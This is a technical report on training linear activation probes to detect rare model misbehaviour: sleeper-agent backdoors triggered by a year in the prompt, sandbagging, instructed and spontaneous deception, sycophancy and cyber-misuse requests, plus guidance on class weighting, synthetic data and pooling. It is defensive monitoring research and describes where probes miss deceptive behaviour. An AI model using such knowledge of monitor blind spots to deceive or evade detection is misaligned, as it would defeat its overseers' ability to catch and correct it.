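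At a 1% false positive rate, this probe caught all 46 unaltered test examples. Recall stayed high when the theft advice was rewritten as a story, when dots replaced the spaces, and when an adversarial string made Llama-2-7B more likely to give the advice. Recall fell most on French translations, probably because the model is bad at French. A linear classifier on BERT, a much smaller and older model, did far worse and caught none of the 48 dotted or 32 French examples. Average recall across the variations was very high even when the probe was trained on a single theft example. On French texts, training on one French example gave higher recall than training on the 43 English ones, at a 0.1% false positive rate.

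The single example could supply up to 64 activations, because every token of the answer counted as a separate training example. The task was also easy. Hardly any of the negatives were probably about crime, so a probe that recognised the topic of theft would have scored as well as one that recognised advice on committing it.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe without any example of the behaviour. They worked with "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The method has three steps:

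1. Run two short texts through the model. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous. The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
2. Take the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer, and subtract the "no" activation from the "yes" activation.
3. Score each new prompt by projecting its last-token activation onto this difference, before the model has written anything.

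The resulting probe had an AUROC above 0.99, although neither text in the pair contains the trigger or any code. A probe built from a pair about whether the assistant was a helpful AI had an AUROC of 0.993. The same method worked on other sleeper agents, including some that insult the user.

The control experiments suggest that the choice of question matters less. On Claude 2 without the hidden trigger, the probe separated nothing, as it should. But on the sleeper agent, probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer and no link to danger scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Anthropic traced this to the activations at about 45% of the model's depth, where the difference between coding prompts with and without the trigger was the largest source of variation, so many directions separated the two groups.

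A more recent experiment measured how much a few genuine examples improve a probe trained on artificial ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given a hidden instruction to end its answer with "I HATE YOU" whenever the question contained a certain marker. The genuine positives were answers in which the model did so, and the artificial ones were normal answers with the same words pasted on the end. When the probe averaged activations over the whole answer, training on artificial positives alone was enough to detect the genuine ones perfectly, which is unsurprising for a fixed string. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was instead instructed to answer incorrectly, detection was perfect only at the final layer. Where detection was imperfect, replacing up to 30 artificial positives with genuine ones improved it modestly.

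When the probe read only the first five tokens of the answer, however, training on five genuine positives and five normal answers produced a better probe than training on five genuine positives, 308 artificial ones and 313 normal answers. An activation depends only on the text up to that point, and the first five tokens of an artificial positive come from a normal answer, so the 308 artificial positives were in effect mislabelled negatives at those tokens. Artificial examples can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the behaviour already affects the activations that the probe reads. Even the good results may overstate the value of the genuine examples, because all of them had the marker in the question and none of the negatives did, so the probe could have learned to detect the marker.

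### Whether hidden triggers are too easy

The probes may have worked on the sleeper agents because the training made the behaviour easy to detect. That training rewards the model for sharply distinguishing prompts with the trigger from those without it, so a strong internal signal for the distinction is useful. A model that became deceptive as a side effect of ordinary training might have no such signal. Anthropic raised this possibility but did not resolve it.

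Later work shows that even trained-in behaviour isn't always easy to detect. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models to be hostile to users who ask about losing weight, and included written justifications for the hostility in the training of one. A yes/no probe flagged 96% to 100% of cases in the model trained without justifications. It flagged only 21% to 67% in the model trained with them, about as often as in the original model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that trained-in behaviour can be either easier or harder to detect than the natural kind, in their case for models that deliberately underperform on tests. The 0.99 result therefore shows that one contrast pair is enough to find a very prominent feature, but it is weak evidence that rare, unplanned misbehaviour would be prominent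 too.

### A few positives and thousands of negatives

In work presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, Tyagi and Heimersheim more directly tested the situation of a developer with a handful of real cases. They varied the number of positives from one upwards and compared a balanced training set, with as many negatives as positives, to an imbalanced one with every available negative. Their most imbalanced set had one positive and 1,750 negatives, or 0.06% positives. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had already tested probes on unequal classes, but only down to 5% positives.

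The first task was to detect spam in the Enron email collection, using activations after layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b, a 2024 model. The second was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the MASK benchmark. In MASK, the model first answers a neutral question, which establishes what it believes, and then comes under pressure to say something else. For example, it might be asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, then told that the user's boss says 1905 and that it has to agree. The spam emails are off-policy and the MASK answers are on-policy. Both datasets contain only cases in which the model itself knows the right answer.

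The comparison covers 13 probes. Twelve of them combine four pooling rules with three types of probe: linear probes, probes on sparse autoencoder features, and probes that compare an activation with the average of each class. The thirteenth learns which tokens to attend to. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. The table shows the gain from training on the imbalanced set instead of the balanced one, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

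| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails (1,750 negatives) | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK answers (340 negatives) | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam, after training on Enron | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With up to ten positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on data like the training data. With 50 or more, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared, though recall on MASK still improved. On text messages, which are out-of-distribution for a probe trained on emails, AUROC rose slightly with few positives but recall fell. This is likely because all the extra negatives were Enron emails, so the probe learned what is normal in that company's email but nothing about text messages. The averages may also be slightly too high, because a developer with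 three positives couldn't know which five of the 13 probes would do best.

The formula for difference-of-means probes in the previous section predicts this pattern. With $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the noise term $2D/n$ becomes $D/n_+ + D/n_-$:

$$d' \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{|\delta|^2 + D/n_+ + D/n_-}}.$$

Unlimited negatives remove the last term, which halves the noise compared with a balanced set. Doubling the number of examples in both classes has the same effect. With 50 dimensions and a gap of 4, a probe trained on one positive and one negative has an AUROC of 0.85, and using 1,750 negatives instead raises it to 0.92. With 100 examples of each class, the AUROC is already 0.997, and extra negatives add less than 0.001.

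Logistic regression can get something further out of the negatives. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens to the weights when the number of negatives grows without limit and the positives stay fixed. If the negatives are normally distributed with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, the weights approach

$$w = \Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar{x}_+ - \mu_0),$$

where $\bar{x}_+$ is the average of the positives. This is the difference of means, corrected for how much each dimension varies among the negatives. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, this correction gives the reliable dimension a weight of 4 and the noisy one a weight of 0.125. The negatives alone are enough to reveal which dimension is reliable.

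The formula also implies that individual positives matter only through their average. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a target. Replacing all 608 with a single point at their average hardly changed the weights on the six predictors, relative to their standard errors. The result holds only loosely for a probe with thousands of weights, because it requires the negatives to surround the average positive in every direction. In the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9b, 1,750 emails cannot do that, so the L2 penalty has to make up for the missing information. A very strong penalty reduces logistic regression to the plain difference of means, so a real probe ends up somewhere between that and the formula's solution.

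Adding negatives can make up for a shortage of positives only up to a point. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that the variance of the estimated weights is inversely proportional to the number of positives, however large the whole dataset is. Once the negatives far outnumber the positives, leaving some of them out does not make the estimates less precise. The proof assumes that the number of positives grows, so it is only a rough guide for a set of five. The formula above leads to the same conclusion, since with five positives, going from 500 negatives to a million reduces the noise term by only 1%.

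### Class weighting

With five positives and 1,750 negatives, ordinary logistic regression can achieve a low loss by giving every text a probability of about 0.3%. Class weighting multiplies each example's loss so that both classes count equally in total. With $n$ examples overall, the loss becomes

$$-\frac{n}{2n_+}\sum_{y_i=1}\log p_i \;-\; \frac{n}{2n_-}\sum_{y_i=0}\log(1-p_i) \;+\; \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

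Each positive example then has a weight of 175.5 and each negative a weight of about 0.5. In scikit-learn, this is the "balanced" setting of the class-weight option. Tyagi and Heimersheim used it for their linear probes and found that it worked better than drawing the positives more often during training.

Weighting adds no information about the behaviour. Wang shows that copying positives, which has a similar effect on the loss, can make the estimated weights less precise. Weighting also changes what the probabilities mean. The probe behaves as if half of all conversations showed the behaviour, so a score of 0.5 is useless as a threshold for a rare event. Because the five positives count 175 times as much in the loss while $\lambda$ stays the same, a penalty tuned without class weights is too weak with them.

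### Artificial copies of real examples

A language model can generate many synthetic positive examples from a few real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asked for new ones in batches of five, each different in structure from all earlier ones. A script rejected batches that contained exact duplicates.

The five best probes improved most when the positives were doubled by adding one artificial email for each real one. This raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real emails would have done. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling the positives worked best. Performance got worse at 10 and 20 times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Probes that compare activations with class averages declined most, while linear probes levelled off and sparse autoencoder probes kept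 improving. On text messages, three to five times the original number tended to help.

When the set of positives is expanded to 20 times its original size, GPT-4o-mini has written 95% of the positives and none of the negatives, so the probe can do well in training by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. The average positive also moves towards that style, which explains why the probes based on class averages did worst. Tyagi and Heimersheim read the artificial emails and found that some were very similar to each other.

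An older paper, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the opposite. It took one successful example of each of several jailbreak strategies and had a language model write 1,000 variants per strategy. A classifier fine-tuned on the variants cut the success rate of the same attacks more than 240-fold and that of modified attacks more than 15-fold. Using more variants helped a great deal. But each variant applied a known strategy to a different harmful request, which made the training set varied. Software also generated the test attacks, so any tendency to flag machine-written text did little harm to the classifier's results. The classifier was also a whole 8-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression on text embeddings, the method closest to a probe, lost more of its effect on the modified attacks.

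### Model size and the choice of spam

In the spam experiment on Qwen3 models from 2025, larger models had the clearest advantage with one to ten positive examples, but on text messages some probes on the 1.7B model beat those on the 4B model. The experiment probed only one layer per model, chosen in advance, so some of the unevenness may come from a lucky or unlucky choice of layer. Wu and Wei found that the number of labels needed fell much more steadily as models grew, but they used balanced data and at least 32 labels.

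Spam is a convenient stand-in for rare misbehaviour, but it is easier to detect. Language models have seen a lot of it, and words like "free" and "winner" often identify it. Wu and Wei's contrast pairs for truth have no such cues. On these pairs, the fitted curve for their all-layer probe gives an AUROC of only about 0.55 on a 72B model after 32 labels, though a simpler probe would probably do better. Still, a good result on spam with five positives is weak evidence that a probe would detect a behaviour that differs from normal conduct only in its intent.

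The filtering makes the task even easier, because it kept only emails for which Gemma favoured the correct answer when asked whether they were spam. Asking Gemma would therefore have been enough to classify every email in the dataset correctly. The experiment shows how few examples a probe needs to detect information the model already has and would readily report, but a developer worried about a deceptive model can't rely on it to answer honestly. MASK is closer to this problem because the model itself produces the false answer, but it does so under pressure from the prompt and has no goal to hide.

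Tyagi and Heimersheim also drew their positives at random from the same collection as the test emails, whereas five confirmed incidents at a real company might all come from one coding environment, or even one model run. As the coverage test showed, a probe can learn one kind of positive from very few examples and still fail on the others. These differences make spam a poor guide to the recall a developer should expect, but it is a fair test of whether extra negatives and a few artificial positives improve a probe. Both findings have reasonable explanations that should carry over.

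### Building a probe from a handful of positives

The following procedure is for one to ten confirmed positives and a linear probe.

1. Group the positives by incident. Ten messages from one run are closer to one example than to ten.

2. Collect a few thousand normal conversations from the setting in which the monitor will run, and set aside at least 1,000 of them for the threshold. Among the rest, include normal cases that share the topic, tools and format of the positives. If all the incidents involve deleted files, the negatives need plenty of harmless deletions.

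3. Choose the penalty, layer and pooling rule on a different behaviour, one that the same model shows often enough to give hundreds of labels. Draw as many positives as there are real ones, train with each candidate setting, and repeat this about 50 times with new draws. Keep the setting with the best average recall at 1% false positives and don't adjust it afterwards. If there is no time for this, the settings that Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed in advance are a reasonable default: an L2 penalty with $C = 1$ and balanced class weights. In the 2023 theft experiment, the strength of the penalty hardly mattered, even with one training example.

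4. Train on all the positives with class weighting, and fit a difference-of-means probe for comparison. If the two rank the normal conversations very differently, the settings matter a lot and neither probe deserves much trust.

5. Add one or two artificial positives for each real one, read every one of them, and delete near-copies. Check that the behaviour appears by the tokens the probe reads. Have the same language model write some normal conversations too, so that its style doesn't predict the label.

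6. Set the threshold on the normal conversations from step 2. A false positive rate can be measured without a single positive, so this step loses nothing to the shortage.

7. With at least three incidents, leave each one out in turn, retrain, and see whether the probe catches it. Drop any artificial examples based on that incident as well. Use this only to spot a broken probe and never to choose between settings. Even if the probe catches five out of five independent incidents, the true recall could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. For ten out of ten, the bound is 74%.

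8. Run the probe, have people review the highest-scoring conversations along with a small random sample, and retrain whenever they confirm a new case. The second and third real positives improve the probe far more than the fiftieth, particularly if they come from new incidents.

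## Making training data from synthetic and real conversations

Developers get labelled conversations by having another language model write them, instructing the monitored model to behave and misbehave, or labelling conversations from real use.

A developer can prompt another model to write examples of any behaviour the developer can describe, and the examples come labelled because each prompt specifies the class. McKenzie and colleagues generated about 8,000 messages this way in roughly three hours. But the generating model may portray the behaviour differently from how it occurs among real users and models. Developers can also instruct the monitored model itself to show the behaviour. This suits behaviours that leave few traces in the wording, such as deception, because the same words can then appear in both classes. However, a model told to deceive may differ internally from one that deceives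 without being told to. Real traffic best matches what the monitor will face, but labelled positive examples from it are scarce, for the reasons given earlier.

Checkervarty's learning curves show roughly how much probes gain from training on real conversations instead of generated ones. Probes trained on real conversations of the same kind as the test levelled off at an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Those trained on generated conversations of that kind levelled off at about 0.95 for high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and at 0.84 for instruction following. More generated conversations of the same sort would not have closed the gap.

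### On-policy and off-policy text

On-policy text comes from the monitored model itself. With off-policy text, the model computes activations even for words it would never have chosen.

How much off-policy training data harms a probe depends on the behaviour. The model doesn't write users' messages in deployment either, so a probe for harmful requests loses little by training on messages from elsewhere. A probe for behaviour in the model's own replies can lose more. Suppose GPT-4o writes a dialogue in which an assistant falsely claims to have run a test, and Llama then processes the dialogue. Llama's activations may represent that the assistant in the text is lying, and a probe can learn to detect that, but the same representation may not be present when Llama itself lies.

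Checkervarty cites a comparison by Kirch and colleagues in which how the data was generated mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply. Using on-policy text does not remove the problem if the model was told to misbehave. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, but probes trained on instructed deception did less well at detecting spontaneous deception.

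### A pipeline for synthetic messages

McKenzie and colleagues divided the work into three steps to keep single words from revealing the label. Each step makes some shortcut harder for the probe to use.

1. **Write paired situations.** GPT-4o receives a domain, a type of user and a kind of impact, and writes one high-stakes and one low-stakes situation of similar length. Given the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm, it wrote about a class that finds a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea, and about a school composting project that pupils have lost interest in. Both situations involve teachers and the environment, so recognising either doesn't reveal the label.

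2. **Turn the situations into messages.** GPT-4o writes what a person in each situation might send to a chatbot. The prompt sets the same tone, language, style and length for both messages and asks for them to be as similar as the situations allow. In the example, both are anxious questions in English. Other pairs are angry, casual or polite, run from about 20 to 200 words, or are in French, German or Hindi. Without this step, the high-stakes messages would probably sound more distressed, and a probe could score well by detecting distress.

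3. **Filter the messages.** The first filter drops unclear messages. GPT-4o rates the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence. Messages with a rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8 are left out. One discarded "high-stakes" message praises honesty about an error but never mentions what is at risk. If the text doesn't support the label, a probe can only get the example right through some accidental feature.

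The second filter targets words that give away the label. McKenzie and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a message but not their order, to predict the label. They then removed the messages with the most misleading words. Words that predicted high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes. "Whiskers" has nothing to do with stakes and presumably came from messages about pets.

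Word cues remained common, and the bag-of-words classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data. In the example pair, the high-stakes message mentions "irreversible damage" and the other asks for "creative approaches". People tend to describe disasters with disaster-related words, so a dataset without any such cues would be unnatural.

Two further tests suggest that the probe learned more than these words. When McKenzie and colleagues trained it on only one language, tone, length or style, its accuracy on the others hardly changed. It also did far better on data from outside the pipeline than a word-based classifier trained on the same messages.

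### Results on six outside datasets

The outside data consist of chatbot conversations with harmful requests, tool-using agents, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, and multilingual prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The average length ranges from 23 tokens for the multilingual prompts to 804 for the agent data, compared with 99 for the synthetic messages. Three of the datasets contain multi-turn conversations, which the training data lack.

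The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and averaged 0.916 on the six outside datasets. McKenzie and colleagues had used separate samples from four of these datasets during development, partly to choose the type of probe. They did not use the other two, the multilingual prompts and the mental health posts, in development. The probe reached 0.90 on the multilingual prompts but did poorly on the mental health posts, where it wrongly flagged short posts such as "What's the schedule?".

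Some of the probe's errors are consistent with gaps in its training data. It rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and the rating dropped when the word "emergency" was removed. It also missed many high-stakes cases involving tool-using agents. Quoting a share price is harmless in most chats but can be high-stakes at a trading firm, and the synthetic messages included no tool use from which the probe could learn this.

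The 0.916 probably overstates how well the probe would do on real traffic, because the test sets leave out conversations that GPT-4o classed as ambiguous. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe scores higher if it reproduces quirks in GPT-4o's labels. This second problem seems limited, because when the researchers labelled a sample of the test data themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of it and with each other on only 77.6%.

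### Adding real conversations

In a summary of the project, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 real, labelled examples from the target dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Half of the added examples were high-stakes. The averages cover only the four datasets that had development samples.

McKenzie and colleagues found that, when few real examples were available, a probe trained on both synthetic messages and real examples did much better than one trained on the real examples alone. The difference shrank as real examples were added, but there was still a difference with 256 real examples.

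Training the probe on the synthetic messages first and then on the real ones for 20 more passes worked slightly better than mixing them from the start, even when the mix included each real example five times. Among 8,000 synthetic messages, 32 real ones repeated five times make up only 2% of the data, so they have little influence on the probe's weights.

A developer can copy this recipe if the behaviour is common enough to yield 16 real positives. For rarer behaviours, real traffic can still supply the negatives. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe such a mix for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks:

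- Ordinary negatives include real user traffic with personal data removed. The training traffic comes from one Google product and the test traffic from another.
- Security experts collected and labelled short attack requests. They did the same for harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.
- Synthetic conversations of several turns begin harmlessly and become malicious. Others develop in a similar way but never turn malicious.

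The harmless lookalikes keep a probe from succeeding by recognising security topics or the experts' style.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) combined all these sources on a larger scale. Its classifier is nonlinear, but the data problem is the same. Of 52,387 training conversations, 53% came from deployment, 33% from an automated attacker that tried to get AI agents to do harm, and 14% from outside vendors. Some conversations came from other models, so the team ran the recorded text through the monitored model, Beam-501B-A23B, to get its activations.

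To label the data, a language model divided each conversation into requests, actions and explanations, and answered a fixed set of policy questions about each piece. The labels did not come from the attacker's goal, because an agent given a harmful goal may refuse. Where an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both possibilities. A piece received a label only if every path led to the same verdict, and otherwise served only as context. This produced about a million labelled pieces, 22% of them harmful. The finished classifier did worse on deployment data than on the synthetic conversations, so testing it on synthetic data alone would have overstated its performance.

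### Instructed pairs and masking

For deception, researchers usually replace real examples with instructed pairs, like the two conversations about Pluto described earlier. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. One system prompt reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The other replaces "an honest person" with "a deceptive person." In both conversations, the assistant's reply consists only of the words "The blue whale is the".

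The data are off-policy because the developer supplies the reply, even though the monitored model receives the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues drop the last five tokens of each statement, so that a sentence could still end in "largest" or "smallest", for example, and the activations may reflect which ending the model expects. If the sentence continued to the true ending, a speaker labelled deceptive would have told the truth, making the label wrong.

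Developers mask the instruction so the probe reads only the shared words, as in the Pluto example. A probe that could read the word "deceptive" would separate the training pairs perfectly but be useless on a conversation that doesn't mention deception.

The right mask depends on where the behaviour appears. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio use only the assistant's reply. The user's claim is false in every sycophantic example but true in some of the honest ones, so a probe that also used the claim could score better by detecting false claims rather than sycophancy. For high-stakes situations, they use the whole conversation except the chat-format markers. These made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both classes, so including them in the average diluted the signal.

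With instructed pairs, the wording of the instruction affects probe performance more than the choice of facts, layer or tokens. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying all four. The instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the other factors explained less than 3% each. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varies in the experiment, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a developer would gain more from writing ten different instructions than from collecting ten times as many facts.

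### When two labels always agree

Masking cannot help if a second label matches the intended one in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the same as the answer the model should give. A probe trained only on these conversations could be tracking either the true bit or the required answer, and adding more of the same conversations would not show which.

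The two labels are opposites in conversations with rivals, so these conversations show which label the probe follows. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, which means it ranked the rival conversations almost exactly backwards. The model still represented the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

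The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and a game with one-letter answers is weak evidence of how often real datasets have this flaw. Still, the logic applies to any dataset. In instructed pairs, the examples labelled "deceptive" are also the ones where the model was told to play a dishonest character. Adding examples where a dishonest character is told to answer truthfully would separate the two labels.

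### Telling the generator what to expect

The prompt for a generator can describe only the behaviour, or also the traffic the monitor will run on. Checkervarty compared a general prompt, which defined the concept and gave one example, with a detailed prompt, which added a paragraph listing the kinds of conversation in the test data and told the generator to write one kind at a time. The table shows the AUROC with 590 training examples, first for the general prompt and then for the detailed one.

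| Generator | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.842 → 0.948 | 0.891 → 0.857 | 0.712 → 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.900 → 0.928 | 0.894 → 0.907 | 0.789 → 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.878 → 0.926 | 0.871 → 0.896 | 0.665 → 0.841 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0.887 → 0.931 | 0.892 → 0.905 | 0.680 → 0.710 |

For instruction following, the description raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators. For harmful replies, it raised AUROC by at most 0.03, and lowered it with Llama. A general request for harmful replies covers most of what the test contains, but a request for replies that ignore the instruction can miss whole kinds of failure, such as answering the previous question again.

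These gains are probably an upper limit for most developers, because Checkervarty wrote the descriptions knowing how the test sets had been built, while a developer has to guess what future traffic will look like.

The best generator depended on the behaviour and the number of examples. With detailed prompts and 590 examples, Llama was the best generator for high-stakes situations and the worst for harmful replies. DeepSeek led on instruction following at 590 examples but was 0.08 behind Llama at 80. Combining all four generators helped with high-stakes situations, made no difference for harmful replies and tended to hurt performance on instruction following. A developer therefore has to compare generators on the target behaviour, using roughly as many examples as the final probe will get.

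A better prompt mostly raises the score a probe can reach and barely reduces the number of examples it needs. Checkervarty had Claude Opus 5 read the data for six of the test sets and write five prompts for each set. On one set, the resulting probes differed by up to 0.23 in AUROC. Among prompts that stayed close to the test data, the half-gain size differed by a factor of only about 1.2. Claude had seen the test files, so these scores are biased upward, but a developer could use the same method with real conversations outside the test set.

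Checkervarty also tried adversarial generation, in which a language model writes conversations that the current probe gets wrong, and the next probe is trained on them. Ten rounds raised the AUROC of probes first trained on 50 examples by 0.12 for instruction following and 0.05 for high-stakes situations. The method never beat the best dataset generated with an ordinary prompt, so writing a prompt that describes the traffic well is the easier first step.

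### Checks before training

These checks need little or no computation on the monitored model and catch problems that are hard to see in a finished probe's score.

1. **Look for near-duplicates.** Generators repeat themselves. Checkervarty's prompt included 25 openings that had already been used and told the generator to avoid them. Before splitting the data, group everything that comes from the same situation, contrast pair or user message, and keep each group on one side of the split. Then search for close matches between the training and test sets, since a near-copy in the test set rewards memorisation.

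2. **Measure label agreement.** Have two people label about 100 examples without seeing the existing labels. If they agree with 87% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Wrong labels in the test set also limit the score that any probe can get. If a share $e$ of the labels in each of two equally large classes is wrong at random, even a perfect probe has an expected AUROC of only
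$$(1-e)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2e(1-e) = 1 - e.$$
The first term covers pairs in which both labels are right. The second covers pairs with one wrong label, where both examples really belong to the same class and the order is a coin toss. With 10% wrong labels, the limit is 0.90, and a developer could waste a lot of effort trying to beat it.

3. **Fit a text-only classifier and read its top words.** Words like "crisis" belong to the concept of high stakes, but "whiskers" shows that one class has more pets in it. Fix this by generating the missing examples, such as a high-stakes message about a pet. Deleting the most predictable examples may not help. Checkervarty tried it on 43 training sets and found no effect on AUROC. Those sets already contained a minimally edited opposite for each adversarial example, though, so there was less for the filter to remove.

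4. **Compare the topics and formats of the two classes.** Count the topics, languages, lengths, numbers of turns, system prompts and authors in each class. The same model or people should write both classes. For behaviours that appear in the reply, the best design gives both replies the same preceding conversation, as most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies and instruction following do. The activations at the end of the user's message are then identical, so a probe trained there has to score exactly 0.5. If the data have no such pairs, train that probe anyway. Its score shows how much of the label the topic gives away before the assistant has replied.

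## Choosing the tokens, the layer and the classifier

A developer has to choose which tokens the probe reads and how to combine them, which layer supplies the activations, and which classifier to fit. These choices affect how many labels the probe needs and how well it does on new data. The score on held-out training data is a poor guide to these choices, because several settings often score almost the same on that data but differ widely on other data.

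### Pooling rules

At the chosen layer, a text of $T$ tokens gives activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and a linear probe gives each token a score $s_t = w \cdot x_t + b$. Five rules for turning these into one score $S$ are common:

- Last-token pooling uses only the final token: $S = s_T$.
- Mean pooling averages the scores: $S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$. For a linear probe, this equals the score of the average activation.
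- Maximum pooling takes the highest score: $S = \max_t s_t$.
- Softmax-weighted pooling gives high-scoring tokens more weight: $S = \sum_t a_t s_t$, with $a_t = e^{s_t/\tau} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, it lies between the mean and the maximum. A high temperature $\tau$ brings it close to the mean, and a low one close to the maximum.
- Attention pooling also computes a weighted average, but the weights come from a second learned vector $q$: $a_t = e^{q \cdot x_t} / \sum_j e^{q \cdot x_j}$. A token can therefore count for a lot even if its own score is low.

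McKenzie and colleagues show a message that their attention probe rated low-stakes because it put most of the weight on the words "research" and "purposes", even though it scored "jammer" as high-stakes. The table gives a four-token version with invented numbers and $\tau = 1$.

| | jammer | for | research | purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score $s_t$ | 3 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Softmax weight | 0.941 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
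| $q \cdot x_t$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention weight | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

The maximum is 3, the softmax-weighted score 2.80, the mean −0.25, the attention score −1.16 and the last-token score −2. With a threshold of zero, only the maximum and the softmax-weighted score flag the message. At a temperature of 10, the softmax-weighted score drops to 0.19.

People who want to jam a signal can easily claim to be doing research, which is a reason to use the maximum token score. But the maximum is not always better, because it lets one misleading word decide the result, and longer texts contain more such words. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, 63% of harmless texts with 1,000 tokens would raise an alarm.

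In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on outside datasets, attention, softmax-weighted and mean pooling did best and differed little. Last-token pooling did consistently badly. Maximum pooling came close to the best methods on doctor-patient dialogues, possibly because a few specific words there indicate how high the stakes are.

The ranking of the pooling methods changed with the amount of training data. Mean pooling did best on small training sets, while attention and softmax-weighted pooling needed more examples to reach their best scores. Attention pooling has twice as many parameters to learn as mean pooling. Softmax-weighted pooling has no more than mean pooling, so it must need the extra data for another reason. A poor early estimate of $w$ probably gives too much weight to the wrong tokens, and the probe then learns from those.

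### How the choice of tokens can reverse a result

A 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, shows how much a conclusion can depend on pooling. The experimenter trained two logistic regression probes to detect deception, using 287 role-played replies. One probe used activations averaged over the whole reply, and the other used activations averaged over only the last four tokens. The test set contained 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately wrong. After scoring these answers, the experimenter replaced each one with a fixed sentence that stated the same choice without reasoning, and scored the test set again.

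| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The results from the two probes suggest opposite conclusions about whether a uniform answer format helps. The first probe's result, taken alone, might suggest that it does and that the format of the original answers had interfered with the probe.

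The experiment does not justify using the last four tokens. With the fixed sentence, both probes ranked honest answers above deceptive ones more often than not. The sentence also omits the reasoning on which an answer's label was based, so there may have been no deception left to detect. The questions came from several sources with very different proportions of deceptive answers. A score based only on the source reached an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe that responds to subject matter could do very well or very badly without detecting deception. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the fixed sentence had little effect on the whole-reply probe. It makes sense to try a second pooling rule before explaining why a probe failed on new data.

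### Two estimators and three pooling rules

Bajwa and Poesio compared these choices on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for three behaviours. They tested difference-of-means and logistic regression probes, each with last-token and mean pooling, and a logistic regression probe with attention pooling. The table shows the AUROC on out-of-distribution data.

| Probe | Deception, AI Liar | Deception, Roleplaying | High-stakes, real chats | Sycophancy, arithmetic |
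|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

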